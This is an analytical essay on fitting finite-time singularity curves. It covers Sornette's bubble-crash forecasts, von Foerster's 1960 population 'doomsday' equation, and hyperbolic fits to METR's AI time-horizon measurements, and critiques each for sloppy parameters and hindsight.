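The forecasts received fifteen good timing scores and only three bad ones, but they were not independent. Woodard and colleagues note that most of the assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the last day of their data. By 13 November, 24 of the 25 wider windows had opened, so a single worldwide fall could count as a success for nearly all of them. The group uploaded the sealed forecasts on 12 November, when some of these corrections had probably begun. A neutral scorer would count most of the fifteen as one success, and would give it less credit than a forecast made a month earlier.

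Some of the best scores also look generous. The 60% window for the FTSE 100 ran from 27 November to 26 December, when the index rose above 6,000 for the first time since mid-2008. The forecast looks good only if the early November peak counts, and that peak falls only in the wider window.

The cotton forecast correctly dated a fall in the price, but not the end of the bubble. Its 60% window covered only two days, 12 and 13 November. The price fell sharply at that time but soon recovered and reached a record in March 2011. The group had diagnosed a cotton bubble in all three rounds. Anyone who bet against cotton at the first diagnosis, in December 2009, would have faced a rise of well over 100% before the final peak.

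### Shanghai in 2015

The Shanghai index rose by 60% between the end of 2014 and 12 June 2015, then lost 43% by 26 August, according to *Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Bubble* (2019), an analysis made four years after the crash. Filimonov and colleagues also worked after the crash, and they used the known peak to decide where to end their sample, so neither study can count as a forecast.

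The claim that Sornette's group called the crash in real time rests on another of its papers, *Real-time prediction and post-mortem analysis* (2015), cited in *Real-time Prediction of Bitcoin Bubble Crashes* (2019). The 2015 paper assesses a bubble diagnosis that the group posted on its public website before the crash. A scorer can credit the diagnosis, since a crash clearly followed, but not critical times that the group estimated later.

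### Confidence indicators and the hype-adjusted model

The 2015 paper also introduced a confidence indicator, which many later studies use. The analyst keeps the end of the data fixed, moves the start forward step by step, and fits the model to every window. The indicator is the share of windows whose fits pass the filters. A higher share means the pattern depends less on the starting date, but the share is not the probability of a crash.

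The result also depends on the filters. In *The 'COVID' Crash of the 2020 U.S. Stock Market*, Shu, Song and Zhu (2021) accept exponents from 0.01 to 0.99 and frequencies from 2 to 25. This frequency range allows each oscillation to be 1.3 to 23 times shorter than the previous one, while the earlier range of 6 to 13 allowed only 1.6 to 2.8 times. Shu and colleagues compensate with additional tests, including one of whether the oscillations stand out from noise.

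They found the bubble pattern in four American share indices before the crash of February and March 2020, when all four lost more than a third of their value in five weeks. They concluded that the market's own instability had caused the crash, rather than the pandemic. But they did the analysis after the crash, and a bubble pattern beforehand does not rule out an outside cause. They also regard a crash that the model fails to detect as probably the result of an outside shock. This rule lets them count detected crashes as support for the model without counting missed ones against it.

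Cao, Shao and colleagues (2025) add news coverage to the log-periodic power law model in *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model*. They fit the ordinary curve and measure how far the price lies above or below it. They then combine this gap with a hype index, which measures how much of the financial news concerns a particular share, and a sentiment score between −1 and 1, which measures the tone of that coverage. A neural network trained on the resulting labels and on market data produces a bubble score over time.

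In this version, a positive gap counts as bubble behavior and a negative one as a possible buying opportunity. The original model treats the whole accelerating curve as the bubble, so the two can classify the same price differently. The labels also depend partly on log-periodic fits, so a network can reproduce them accurately by learning to imitate the fits, whether or not the fits identify real bubbles.

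In a backtest on American shares from 2018 to 2024, a trading strategy based on the score earned an average of 34% a year. Cao and colleagues also report that the model is cautious and so gives few false positives. The period includes the first two years of the AI share boom, but profits on past data do not test whether the model can forecast a crash date in advance, because a strategy can profit from holding rising shares without predicting when a bubble will end.

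### Counting the alarms that came to nothing

Sornette's group scans thousands of price series each week and publishes forecasts for those with the strongest patterns. The simulations by Johansen and colleagues suggest that a scan of this size will find many such patterns by chance. The sealed experiment prevents the group from hiding failed forecasts, but it does not show how many unselected series had similar patterns, or how many crashed without such a pattern.

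An error diagram plots the share of crashes that a method misses against the share of time it spends on alert. Alert time matters because a method that is always on alert misses no crashes but has no value. Random alarms covering 20% of the time should miss about 80% of crashes, so a useful method on alert for that long has to miss clearly fewer.

In *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets*, Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010) used such diagrams to score the model on data they had not used to set it up. This tests the model better than a list of famous crashes does, but because the data came from the past, researchers' choices could still reflect what they already knew about those years. Graf von Bothmer and Meister's earlier search of the Dow Jones suggests that misses are common too.

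### Diagnosis without a date

Supporters reply that these scores put too much weight on the date. In their theory, a bubble makes the market increasingly unstable until almost any disturbance can end it. The model should be able to detect the instability, but the exact day the bubble ends depends on chance. Sornette told Swissinfo that once an analyst can diagnose a bubble, "predicting the ultimate end point might be secondary".

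Jiang and colleagues cite Shanghai in 2009 as an example. The market turned while bank lending was still growing at about 35% a year, close to its fastest rate, and they saw no major change in economic conditions that could explain the fall. A market that has become unstable can turn without important news. But share prices often fall without an obvious cause, so this case fits the theory without confirming it.

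Even a correct diagnosis of a bubble has limited value to an investor who does not know when it will end. Silvio Borner, an economist at the University of Basel, told Swissinfo that someone who bets against a bubble too early can lose everything. An undated warning is more useful to a bank regulator, because extra capital protects a bank whether prices fall next month or next year.

Supporters could test the claim about instability without forecasting critical times. They would seal a list of assets the model flagged and a list of similar assets it did not, then compare how many in each group fall by 20% over the next six months. If the true rates were 30% and 10%, the test would need about 60 independent assets in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment's first three rounds produced 38 diagnoses, including several of the same asset, and had no comparison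 group.

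## World population and the singularity dated 13 November 2026

The best-known singularity fit outside finance has a clearer outcome than crash forecasts, whose success is often debatable. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to about two thousand years of world population estimates. The curve becomes infinite in late 2026, and the paper's title gives the date as Friday, 13 November. That day has now passed. The world population is about 8.3 billion, according to the UN figure that DeGeurin (2026) cites in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

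### More people, faster growth

Standard population models assumed that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans are different because they communicate. People can form coalitions until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population then copes better with hazards and improves its own living conditions, so it grows faster per head. They wrote this as

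growth rate = a₀ · N^(1/k)

where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants. The solution is

N(t) = K / (t₀ − t)^k

with K another constant and t₀ the critical time. If k is 1, this is a hyperbola, and the growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left. Total growth per year is then proportional to N², which meets Ord's condition for a singularity. Each doubling takes half the time left, or about 34 years from 1960 and five or six from 2016.

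The team collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted all three constants by least squares:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. The stated error was 0.009 for the exponent and 5.5 years for the date. The fraction 0.87 corresponds to 13 November, but an error range of eleven years is too wide for the exact day to be meaningful. The day was also von Foerster's birthday, and *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said the choice was a joke.

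The paper expressed confidence in the year. It calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the forecast required extrapolating only 4% beyond the last observation. The extrapolation was riskier than that percentage suggests, because the 4% is a share of the time covered and the formula puts most of the growth at the end. It gives 2.7 billion people for 1958 and an infinite number 69 years later.

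The 5.5-year error also measures only how precisely the data determine t₀ if the formula remains true. It does not include the chance that the formula will stop being true.

### Ahead of schedule until the 1990s

Demographers objected at once. The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month*, 2026). But the population exceeded the formula's predictions for about three decades. The table compares the actual and predicted populations at dates given in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) and, for 2023, in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025). The growth rates are yearly averages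 since the previous row.

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Actual growth | Formula's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | | |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 8.1 | 54 | 1.3% | 9.1% |

The forecast is wrong even allowing for the stated error in t₀. If t₀ moves to the end of its range, in mid-2032, the formula still gives about 21 billion people for 2023.

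The formula's failure showed in the growth rate much earlier than in the population. Growth peaked at about 2.1% a year around 1970 and fell below the formula's rate during the 1970s. But by 1974 the population was about 12% above the formula's value, and slower growth took some twenty years to close that gap. In August 1987, *The day the world population reached five billion* (1987) reported that world population growth was slowing. The following month *Science* published Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in Umpleby, *Papers on World Population*). Both were correct, because growth had slowed but the population was still above the formula's value.

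This lag may explain why later writers date the failure so differently. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), which analyzes relative growth rates, finds that a different growth pattern began about six decades ago. The historian Alan MacEachern, who compared the formula's projections with the actual population, told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993.

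### A critical time that kept receding

Johansen and Sornette returned to the problem with data up to the end of the 1990s. A plain power law put the population singularity in 2078. They considered this date unreliable because many curves fitted almost equally well, and added log-periodic oscillations like those in their work on crashes. The best fit then gave 2056, and the typical error fell by almost three quarters. However, they fitted seven parameters to at most 19 data points. They noted that the figures for past centuries came from statistical models, so an oscillation in the data may partly reflect how demographers filled the gaps.

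They checked the date by leaving out recent observations.

| Data up to | Estimated critical time | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Johansen and Sornette set aside the 1970 result as a discrepancy and summarized the others as 2052 ± 10, which they called "rather well-constrained". But the estimated dates move steadily later, and after thirty more years of data, the predicted singularity was about as far away as before. If population were approaching a fixed critical time, the estimates should scatter around one date while the time left shrinks.

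They saw further support in the economy, where they found the same critical time, but some of this agreement came from their method. For world output and most of the share indices, they chose a few dates between 2040 and 2060 and checked that a power law fitted reasonably well with each. For the Dow Jones index, extended back to 1790, they let the date vary and found five acceptable fits, with critical times of 2007, 2009, 2046, 2053 and 2067. The 2053 fit matched the population result, but its typical error was almost the same as that of the 2046 fit (0.23582 against 0.23584).

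The Dow fit also forecast that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600, which is what steady growth of 5% a year from the start of 2000 would have produced.

Their economic theory may be more useful than their dates. They describe a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which more people produce more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. Output per person stays at subsistence level, and population growth is again proportional to N². They then consider a version with a fixed population, in which knowledge A and capital K increase each other and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to A^θ · K^β. A singularity requires θ to be above 1 if capital is constant, but only θ + β to be above 1 if capital grows too. If θ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, there is a singularity only if capital grows along with knowledge.

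By 2001 population growth had been slowing for three decades. Johansen and Sornette argued that real systems always smooth out a mathematical singularity, and that a slowdown 80 years before the critical time was late in a 2,000-year record. They took it as a sign that humanity was entering the transition. If so, both acceleration and deceleration support the theory, and population data can hardly count against it. The 80 years also matter because a hyperbola that has grown 25-fold by then still has infinite growth ahead.

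### From a singularity to a peak in 2030

Yakovenko checked for hyperbolic growth by plotting 1/N against time, where N is world population. If growth is hyperbolic, the plot is a straight line that falls to zero at the critical time. With data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, he found such a line only between about 1700 and 2000. Extended forward, it reaches zero in 2030, close to the 1960 estimate of 2026.

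Before 1700, population followed a different curve, with a singularity in the year 3130. The speed of growth then quadrupled around 1693, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. This undermines the claim about Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, because data from before the change give a date more than a thousand years too late. The feedback therefore changed in strength at least once before it failed.

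After 2000, the plotted values of 1/N rise above the straight line. Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak:

N(t) = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

where C is 263 billion person-years. Far from 2030 this is almost the same as the hyperbola, but in 2030 it reaches a maximum of 8.23 billion. It then falls as symmetrically as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062. The UN expects the peak only in the mid-2080s, and its current figure of about 8.3 billion is already above Yakovenko's maximum. The comparison isn't exact, because he fitted World Bank data, which run slightly below the UN's.

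Yakovenko's new formula follows the size of the population well for three centuries but fits its growth rate less well. He argues that growth had to stop accelerating once the time it takes to multiply the population by e (about 2.7) had shrunk to roughly a human lifetime. In his formula this time never falls below 64 years, so growth peaks at 1.6% a year, in 1998. Actual growth peaked almost thirty years earlier, around 1970, at 2.1% a year, which corresponds to about 48 years.

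### How the feedback failed

The long fit is good evidence that population growth was self-reinforcing. Johansen and Sornette report two findings by Kremer that also support this. Over most of history the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population, and among regions cut off from each other, those with more people made faster technical progress. The fit can't identify the mechanism, though, because explanations based on coalitions (von Foerster), ideas (Kremer) and fossil fuels (Yakovenko) all lead to growth proportional to N².

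None of this evidence shows how long the feedback would last. It required more people to produce better technology, and better technology to produce more people. The second condition stopped holding as people became richer and had fewer children, and output per person rose instead of staying at subsistence level. Population totals up to 1958 showed no sign of this because growth was still speeding up. A more precise fit to the same totals would have narrowed the error on the critical time without showing that the process was about to change.

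Population growth stopped accelerating around 1970, 57 years before the formula's critical time, so the critical time was no guide to when the acceleration would end. Early critics pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, but that limit was no guide either, because the formula would not have reached it until mid-2025. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the hyperbola as an approximation to a more general growth law. The approximation is valid only while the population is small, which is not the case near the singularity, so even under that law the formula is least reliable close to its critical time.

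Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that the date was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster and colleagues expected some form of control to keep population within bounds. In their last section, they do call for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population constant, but warn that establishing one would be extraordinarily difficult. They calculated that it would have to halve the birth rate, to just over two children per family, and mentioned laws and heavy taxes on larger families as possible means. The global birth rate is now roughly half its 1960 level, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. Cohen attributes the fall to people choosing to have fewer children, which the equation had no term for.

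## Singularity curves fitted to AI time horizons

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a contributor to the forum LessWrong fitted a hyperbola-like curve to measurements of AI ability. One version of the fit became infinite on 15 November 2026, two days after the population singularity. The date depended on an exponent the contributor had to assume, and the comparison that favored the curve over an exponential contained a mistake.

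### What the time horizon measures

The measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts each task, normally six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the analysts fit an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. One way to write it is

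success probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β · log₂ d))

where d is the human working time in minutes. The constant α sets the success rate on one-minute tasks, and β is negative because longer tasks are harder. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 2^(−α/β). GPT-5 has an α of about 4.1 and a β of about −0.58, which gives 134 minutes. With unrounded values it is 137 minutes, or 2 hours 17 minutes. This is a measure of difficulty, not of how long the model works, which is usually much less.

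The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025 and has grown faster since. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would take more than a year to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top.

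The interval is so wide because the test had few tasks left that were hard enough to challenge the model. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the current version of the suite take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and none takes more than 30 hours (METR, 2026). Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's ability.

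In METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) included longer tasks and warned that capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

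A finite set of tasks cannot show that a model's time horizon is infinite, because solving every task would establish only a lower bound on the horizon, whether its true value was a month or unlimited.

### Measurement errors that bend the curve

If METR overstated every human time by the same factor, each horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time and any fitted critical time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that depends on task length could still distort the doubling time. For example, if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks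 would be too short.

The time-horizon scale itself causes a second distortion of this kind. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult tasks of each length are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rises for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of that time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models improved steadily, their time horizons would rise quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then more slowly. Depending on where the sample ended, an analyst could mistake this for acceleration or deceleration.

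### A critical time for every exponent

The LessWrong contributor borrowed the curve from condensed-matter physics, in which some quantities go to infinity as a material approaches a phase transition. It is

H = C / (tS − t)^q

where H is the time horizon, tS the critical time and C a constant. With q = 1 this is the hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population. The growth rate is q divided by the time left, and the speed of growth is proportional to H^(1 + 1/q), so a lower q means stronger feedback. With q = 1, each doubling of the horizon doubles its growth rate. With q = 3, the growth rate doubles only after the horizon has grown eightfold.

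The contributor fixed q at several values and estimated the critical time for each. The last column gives the time each curve takes to go from a one-month horizon to infinity.

| q | Speed of growth proportional to | Critical time | From one month to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H² | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | H^1.5 | 6 May 2026 | 32 days |
| 3 | H^1.33 | 15 November 2026 | 111 days |
| 4 | H^1.25 | 29 May 2027 | 225 days |
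| 5 | H^1.2 | 11 December 2027 | 362 days |

Each increase of 1 in the exponent q moves the critical time about half a year later, because the data determine little besides the recent growth rate. In mid-April 2025, all five curves have a doubling time between 4.4 and 4.7 months. The growth rate is q divided by the time left until the critical time, so a higher q with the same growth rate means proportionally more time left.

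The fit kept improving as q rose, up to about 40, but the contributor preferred values no higher than 3. One reason was that exponents in physics are usually close to 1. The other was an assumption that a model able to do month-long tasks could soon do tasks of any length, so the last column should show a few months at most. The critical time therefore came from a view about AI rather than from the measurements. If the spacing in the table continues, q = 40 puts the singularity at around 2047. A curve with such a high exponent is almost an exponential over the years with data, so the improving fit was already a sign that an exponential would fit well.

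### Raw values against logarithms

The original post reported that the hyperbola with q = 1 had a third of the exponential's squared error, and that hyperbolas with higher exponents had even less. Another LessWrong user read the code and found that it fitted the hyperbolas by minimizing errors in the horizon itself, but fitted the exponential by minimizing errors in the logarithm of the horizon. It then compared the curves by their errors in the horizon, which only the hyperbolas had been fitted to minimize.

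Squared error in hours gives recent models much more weight than squared error in logarithms. A 10% miss is 0.01 hours for a six-minute horizon and 0.2 hours for a two-hour one, so the second miss counts 400 times as much when squared, whereas the two count equally in logarithms. An exponential fitted to logarithms follows the early models closely at the expense of the latest ones, which dominate when fits are compared in hours.

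| Curve | Fitted to | Total error in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, as first compared | Logarithms | 1.292 |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | Raw values | 0.209 |
| Exponential, corrected | Raw values | 0.107 |

When both curves are fitted with the same method, the exponential has about half the hyperbola's error. It was also the better fit when the user fitted both to logarithms. The original contributor accepted the correction and added it to the top of the post. METR had already found in March 2025 that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola for models released since 2019.

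But a curve that fits past data better won't necessarily predict the future better. The user who found the error also tried a double exponential, which was almost indistinguishable from the exponential by eye but implies much faster growth later. An S-shaped curve that levels off had a lower error than the exponential, partly because it has more parameters. A Bayesian reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, likewise found that rival curves scored almost the same on the existing data but gave very different forecasts.

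More than a year of later measurements allow a partial check of these curves. The table extends the corrected exponential and the hyperbolas, counting a month as 167 working hours. On that assumption, all of them come within a few minutes of GPT-5's measured time horizon.

| Curve | Early February 2026 | Mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5.6 hours | 17 hours |
| q = 2 | 21 hours | Past the singularity |
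| q = 3 | 10 hours | 1,000 hours |
| q = 4 | 8 hours | 99 hours |
| q = 5 | 7 hours | 55 hours |
| Measured | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | About 40 hours |

The February measurement, for Claude Opus 4.6, is compatible with every curve in the table. The September measurement, for GPT-6 Astra, rules out exponents of 3 and below, the ones the contributor considered plausible. The original exponential was too low by more than a factor of two, a larger error than that of the q = 5 curve, which was too high by a factor of 1.4. An exponential that starts from GPT-5 and doubles every 3.6 months reaches 29 hours and misses by about the same factor as q = 5, though that rate was known only afterward. METR changed its tasks twice in 2026, so the measurements are not perfectly comparable.

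### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared curves in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by how well they predicted the performance of AI models left out of the fitting. It used four measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's own index of results on many benchmarks, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

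For the time horizon, the analysts first fitted each curve to the AI models released up to January 2024 and measured its errors over the following six months, a period they had chosen in advance. They then added one more observation, refitted the curve, and measured its errors again, repeating this to the end of the data. This expanding window penalizes a curve that fits old data closely but forecasts badly.

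The eight candidate curves were a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with one optional break, a slightly accelerating line, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola. They model the logarithm of the horizon, so the straight line means the horizon in hours grows exponentially, and the exponential means it grows double-exponentially.

Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, and the two separate lines predicted best on those three. Reasoning models, which produce many intermediate steps before answering, started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Its tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so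 a change of pace could easily have been missed.

Two straight lines on a logarithmic scale represent one exponential followed by a steeper one. Growth becomes faster, but the percentage rate doesn't keep rising and there is no critical time. The evidence for this shape over continuous acceleration is limited. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not estimate the growth rate precisely. The two-line fit also benefits from hindsight, since it groups AI models by a distinction that analysts knew by 2026 to be important.

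Epoch AI's hyperbola rises much faster than the LessWrong curve as the singularity approaches. It makes the logarithm of the horizon hyperbolic, so each halving of the time left squares the ratio of the horizon to its starting scale. In the LessWrong curve with q = 1, each halving only doubles the horizon. None of the eight candidates has the LessWrong form, so the evidence for the LessWrong curve's poor record comes from the corrected comparison and the later measurements.

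The three accelerating measures are also not independent evidence, because they draw on many of the same models and all concentrate on programming and mathematics. In those fields, a computer can check answers and developers can train models on the results.

A measure without a task ceiling shows a similar, more recent acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted a fixed sample of the company's code after their initial training. Their prediction error (log-perplexity) fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, about seven times as fast. Two line segments fit the data well, but with so few months of data after the break, the change could also be the start of a curve that keeps steepening.

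### Why the horizon might become infinite

The main argument for a singularity in the time horizon is that people can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that matched them at everything should have no upper limit on its horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become superexponential at some point, whether or not the past trend curves upward. METR (2026) considers this a good argument, but notes that there is little data on how superexponential the growth would be, and forecasts are highly sensitive to that.

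The argument conflicts with METR's definition of the time horizon, which requires 50% success regardless of how often people succeed. The horizon, 2^(−α/β), becomes infinite only if β reaches zero, which would mean that longer tasks were no harder than shorter ones. People don't meet that standard, since METR's own professionals had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's.

A later LessWrong analysis therefore proposed a human-relative horizon, the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than the professionals. If αₕ and βₕ describe the human success curve, the two curves cross at

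2^((αₕ − α) / (β − βₕ))

This measure becomes infinite once the AI's success rate falls no faster than the human rate as tasks get longer. The human slope was −0.39 and GPT-5's was −0.58, and the two curves crossed at about four and a half hours. A hyperbola fitted the measure better than an exponential, although the ranking depended on which early models were included. The estimated critical time was in 2026 with METR's human results, and between late 2026 and 2027 with hypothetical stronger human results.

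The measure proved unstable with the next model, Claude Opus 4.5. Its slope was −0.40, almost equal to the human one, which gave it a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The previous frontier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 440 minutes. METR has said that it gave its professionals weak incentives, so the analysis was also run with an assumed human success rate of 50% on 16-hour tasks, instead of the fitted curve's 22%. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 then fell to 36 minutes. The horizon becomes infinite when the AI and human slopes are equal, because the calculation divides by the gap between them. That point would mark the date on which the AI overtook a particular group of people on a fitted curve, and the AI's ability could improve at a steady pace before and after it.

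### Hilton's case for the exponential

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued in 2025 that forecasters should give superexponential fits to the time horizon no more than about 5% weight. He expects faster-than-exponential growth eventually, once AI speeds up AI research enough, but he argued that the existing measurements contain almost no information about when or how that will happen.

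He attributed the recent speed-up to training reasoning models by reinforcement learning, a new technique in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts. Developers began with little computing power for this and could increase it very quickly. Once this training costs about as much as older kinds, its budget can grow no faster than theirs, and progress should slow toward the earlier trend. Another technique might bring another burst, but the shape of this one does not help predict when.

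Hilton also gave a reason to expect exponential growth in particular. An AI gets feedback half as often on a task twice as long, so training for twice the horizon should take about twice the computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, so does the horizon.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project disagree on conceptual grounds. They think that long projects depend on general skills, such as planning and correcting one's own errors, and that an AI with those skills can apply them to projects of any length. Going from one year to 100,000 years should then require fewer new skills than going from one second to one day, although both increase the length roughly 100,000 times. Hilton doubts that such skills exist. He thinks a project of ten million working years is harder than ten projects of a million years each, because someone has to combine the ten results. Even without that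 extra work, a system that completes 99% of million-year projects would complete ten in a row only about 90% of the time, so its reliability would still fall with length. One of the forecasters accepted this as the main argument against a finite-time singularity, but found it hard to believe that a system at the limits of intelligence would almost always fail at some very long task.

Hilton recommended fitting an exponential to as many past years as the forecast looks ahead, with wide error bars. In 2026 this was more accurate than the hyperbolas with low exponents, though it underestimated growth. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. This forecast was based mainly on the long-run trend, with some allowance for faster growth. The reported time horizon had reached a work week, or 40 hours, by November.

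One of Hilton's premises, his 2025 judgment that AI contributed too little to AI research to affect the trend, has since weakened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal evidence at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

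AI progress in mathematics later surprised Hilton, and he asked whether the human-time horizon there had grown superexponentially. Someone pointed out in reply that Epoch AI's mathematics index showed no clear acceleration apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. Hilton answered that the index could rise steadily while the equivalent human working time accelerated, so the time horizon has to be measured separately.

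### What carries over from the crash model

The form of the log-periodic power law comes from a theory of markets, most of which has no counterpart in AI. In that theory, a no-arbitrage condition links the growth rate to the crash hazard, because holders of an asset need compensation for a possible crash. AI capability is not such an asset, so the condition doesn't apply and the critical time is no longer the most likely date of a crash. The limit on the exponent that kept the price finite doesn't apply either, and the curves fitted to time horizons go to infinity.

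The log-periodic oscillations also lose their rationale, since they were attributed to a hierarchy of imitating traders. An analyst could still find them in AI data, because the best available model improves in steps, one per release, and if releases come closer together, the steps shorten much as log-periodic oscillations do. Epoch AI interpolated between releases in one version of its analysis because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. A seven-parameter fit to a few dozen models could easily produce a critical time that is an artifact of the release schedule.

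Dropping the oscillations weakens the method, because they accounted for most of the improvement in fit before the 1987 crash and helped to locate the critical time. The AI fits use only a power law, in which changes in the critical time and the exponent can offset each other almost perfectly (the same sloppiness as in the crash fits). Past bubbles gave analysts a usual range for the exponent, but there are no past AI singularities to provide one.

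A power law is still a reasonable hypothesis if AI progress feeds on itself, and METR's assessment at Anthropic gives some evidence that it does, but not enough to date a singularity. If capabilities follow the LessWrong curve, and the speed that METR estimated is the curve's growth rate, then a doubling of that rate means the time left until the singularity has halved, whatever the value of q. The two periods that METR compared are centered about 1.3 years apart, around the start of 2025 and April 2026. A doubling between them therefore puts the singularity 1.3 years after the second date, in the summer of 2027. A speed-up of 3 times puts it in December 2026, and one of 1.3 times in the middle of 2030. The same estimates also fit a single permanent increase in speed, which has no critical time.

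## Explosive-root tests applied to AI capability data

A critical time is hard to estimate from a short AI series, because a later date and a higher exponent give almost the same curve. An explosive-root test only has to show that the logarithm of capability grows faster the higher it already is.

Skrobotov's 2022 list of published uses of these tests extends beyond asset prices to the ratio of American public debt to GDP and the Yugoslav hyperinflation, but it includes no study of AI capability, computing power or research output. The later studies of AI stocks test share prices, not what AI systems can do. Whether the tests would work on capability data therefore depends on whether their assumptions hold for that data.

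### Critical values for a series with a strong trend

The usual null hypothesis is a random walk with negligible drift, but AI capability has risen steadily for years. Suppose log capability gains 0.25 a quarter, a doubling about every eight months, and random shocks of typical size 0.2 push it up or down each quarter. Over 30 quarters the drift adds 7.5, nearly seven times the net effect of the shocks, which is typically about 1.1.

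With drift this strong, the usual threshold for a single ADF test would wrongly flag more than half of series that have no explosive root. The SADF threshold has to rise too. Phillips and colleagues calculated it for several strengths of drift, using series of 100 observations with a first window of 40. They also counted how often the test detected a bubble at each threshold, when the bubble lasted ten periods and had a root of 1.063.

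| Drift per period, as a multiple of the typical shock | 5% critical value of the SADF | Bubbles detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.20 | 51% |
| 0.16 | 1.57 | 40% |
| 0.40 | 2.22 | 22% |
| 1 | 2.62 | 13% |

Every row uses the same simulated bubbles, so the higher threshold alone eliminates three quarters of the detections. The loss is smaller with 400 observations, where the detection rate falls from 73% to 44%.

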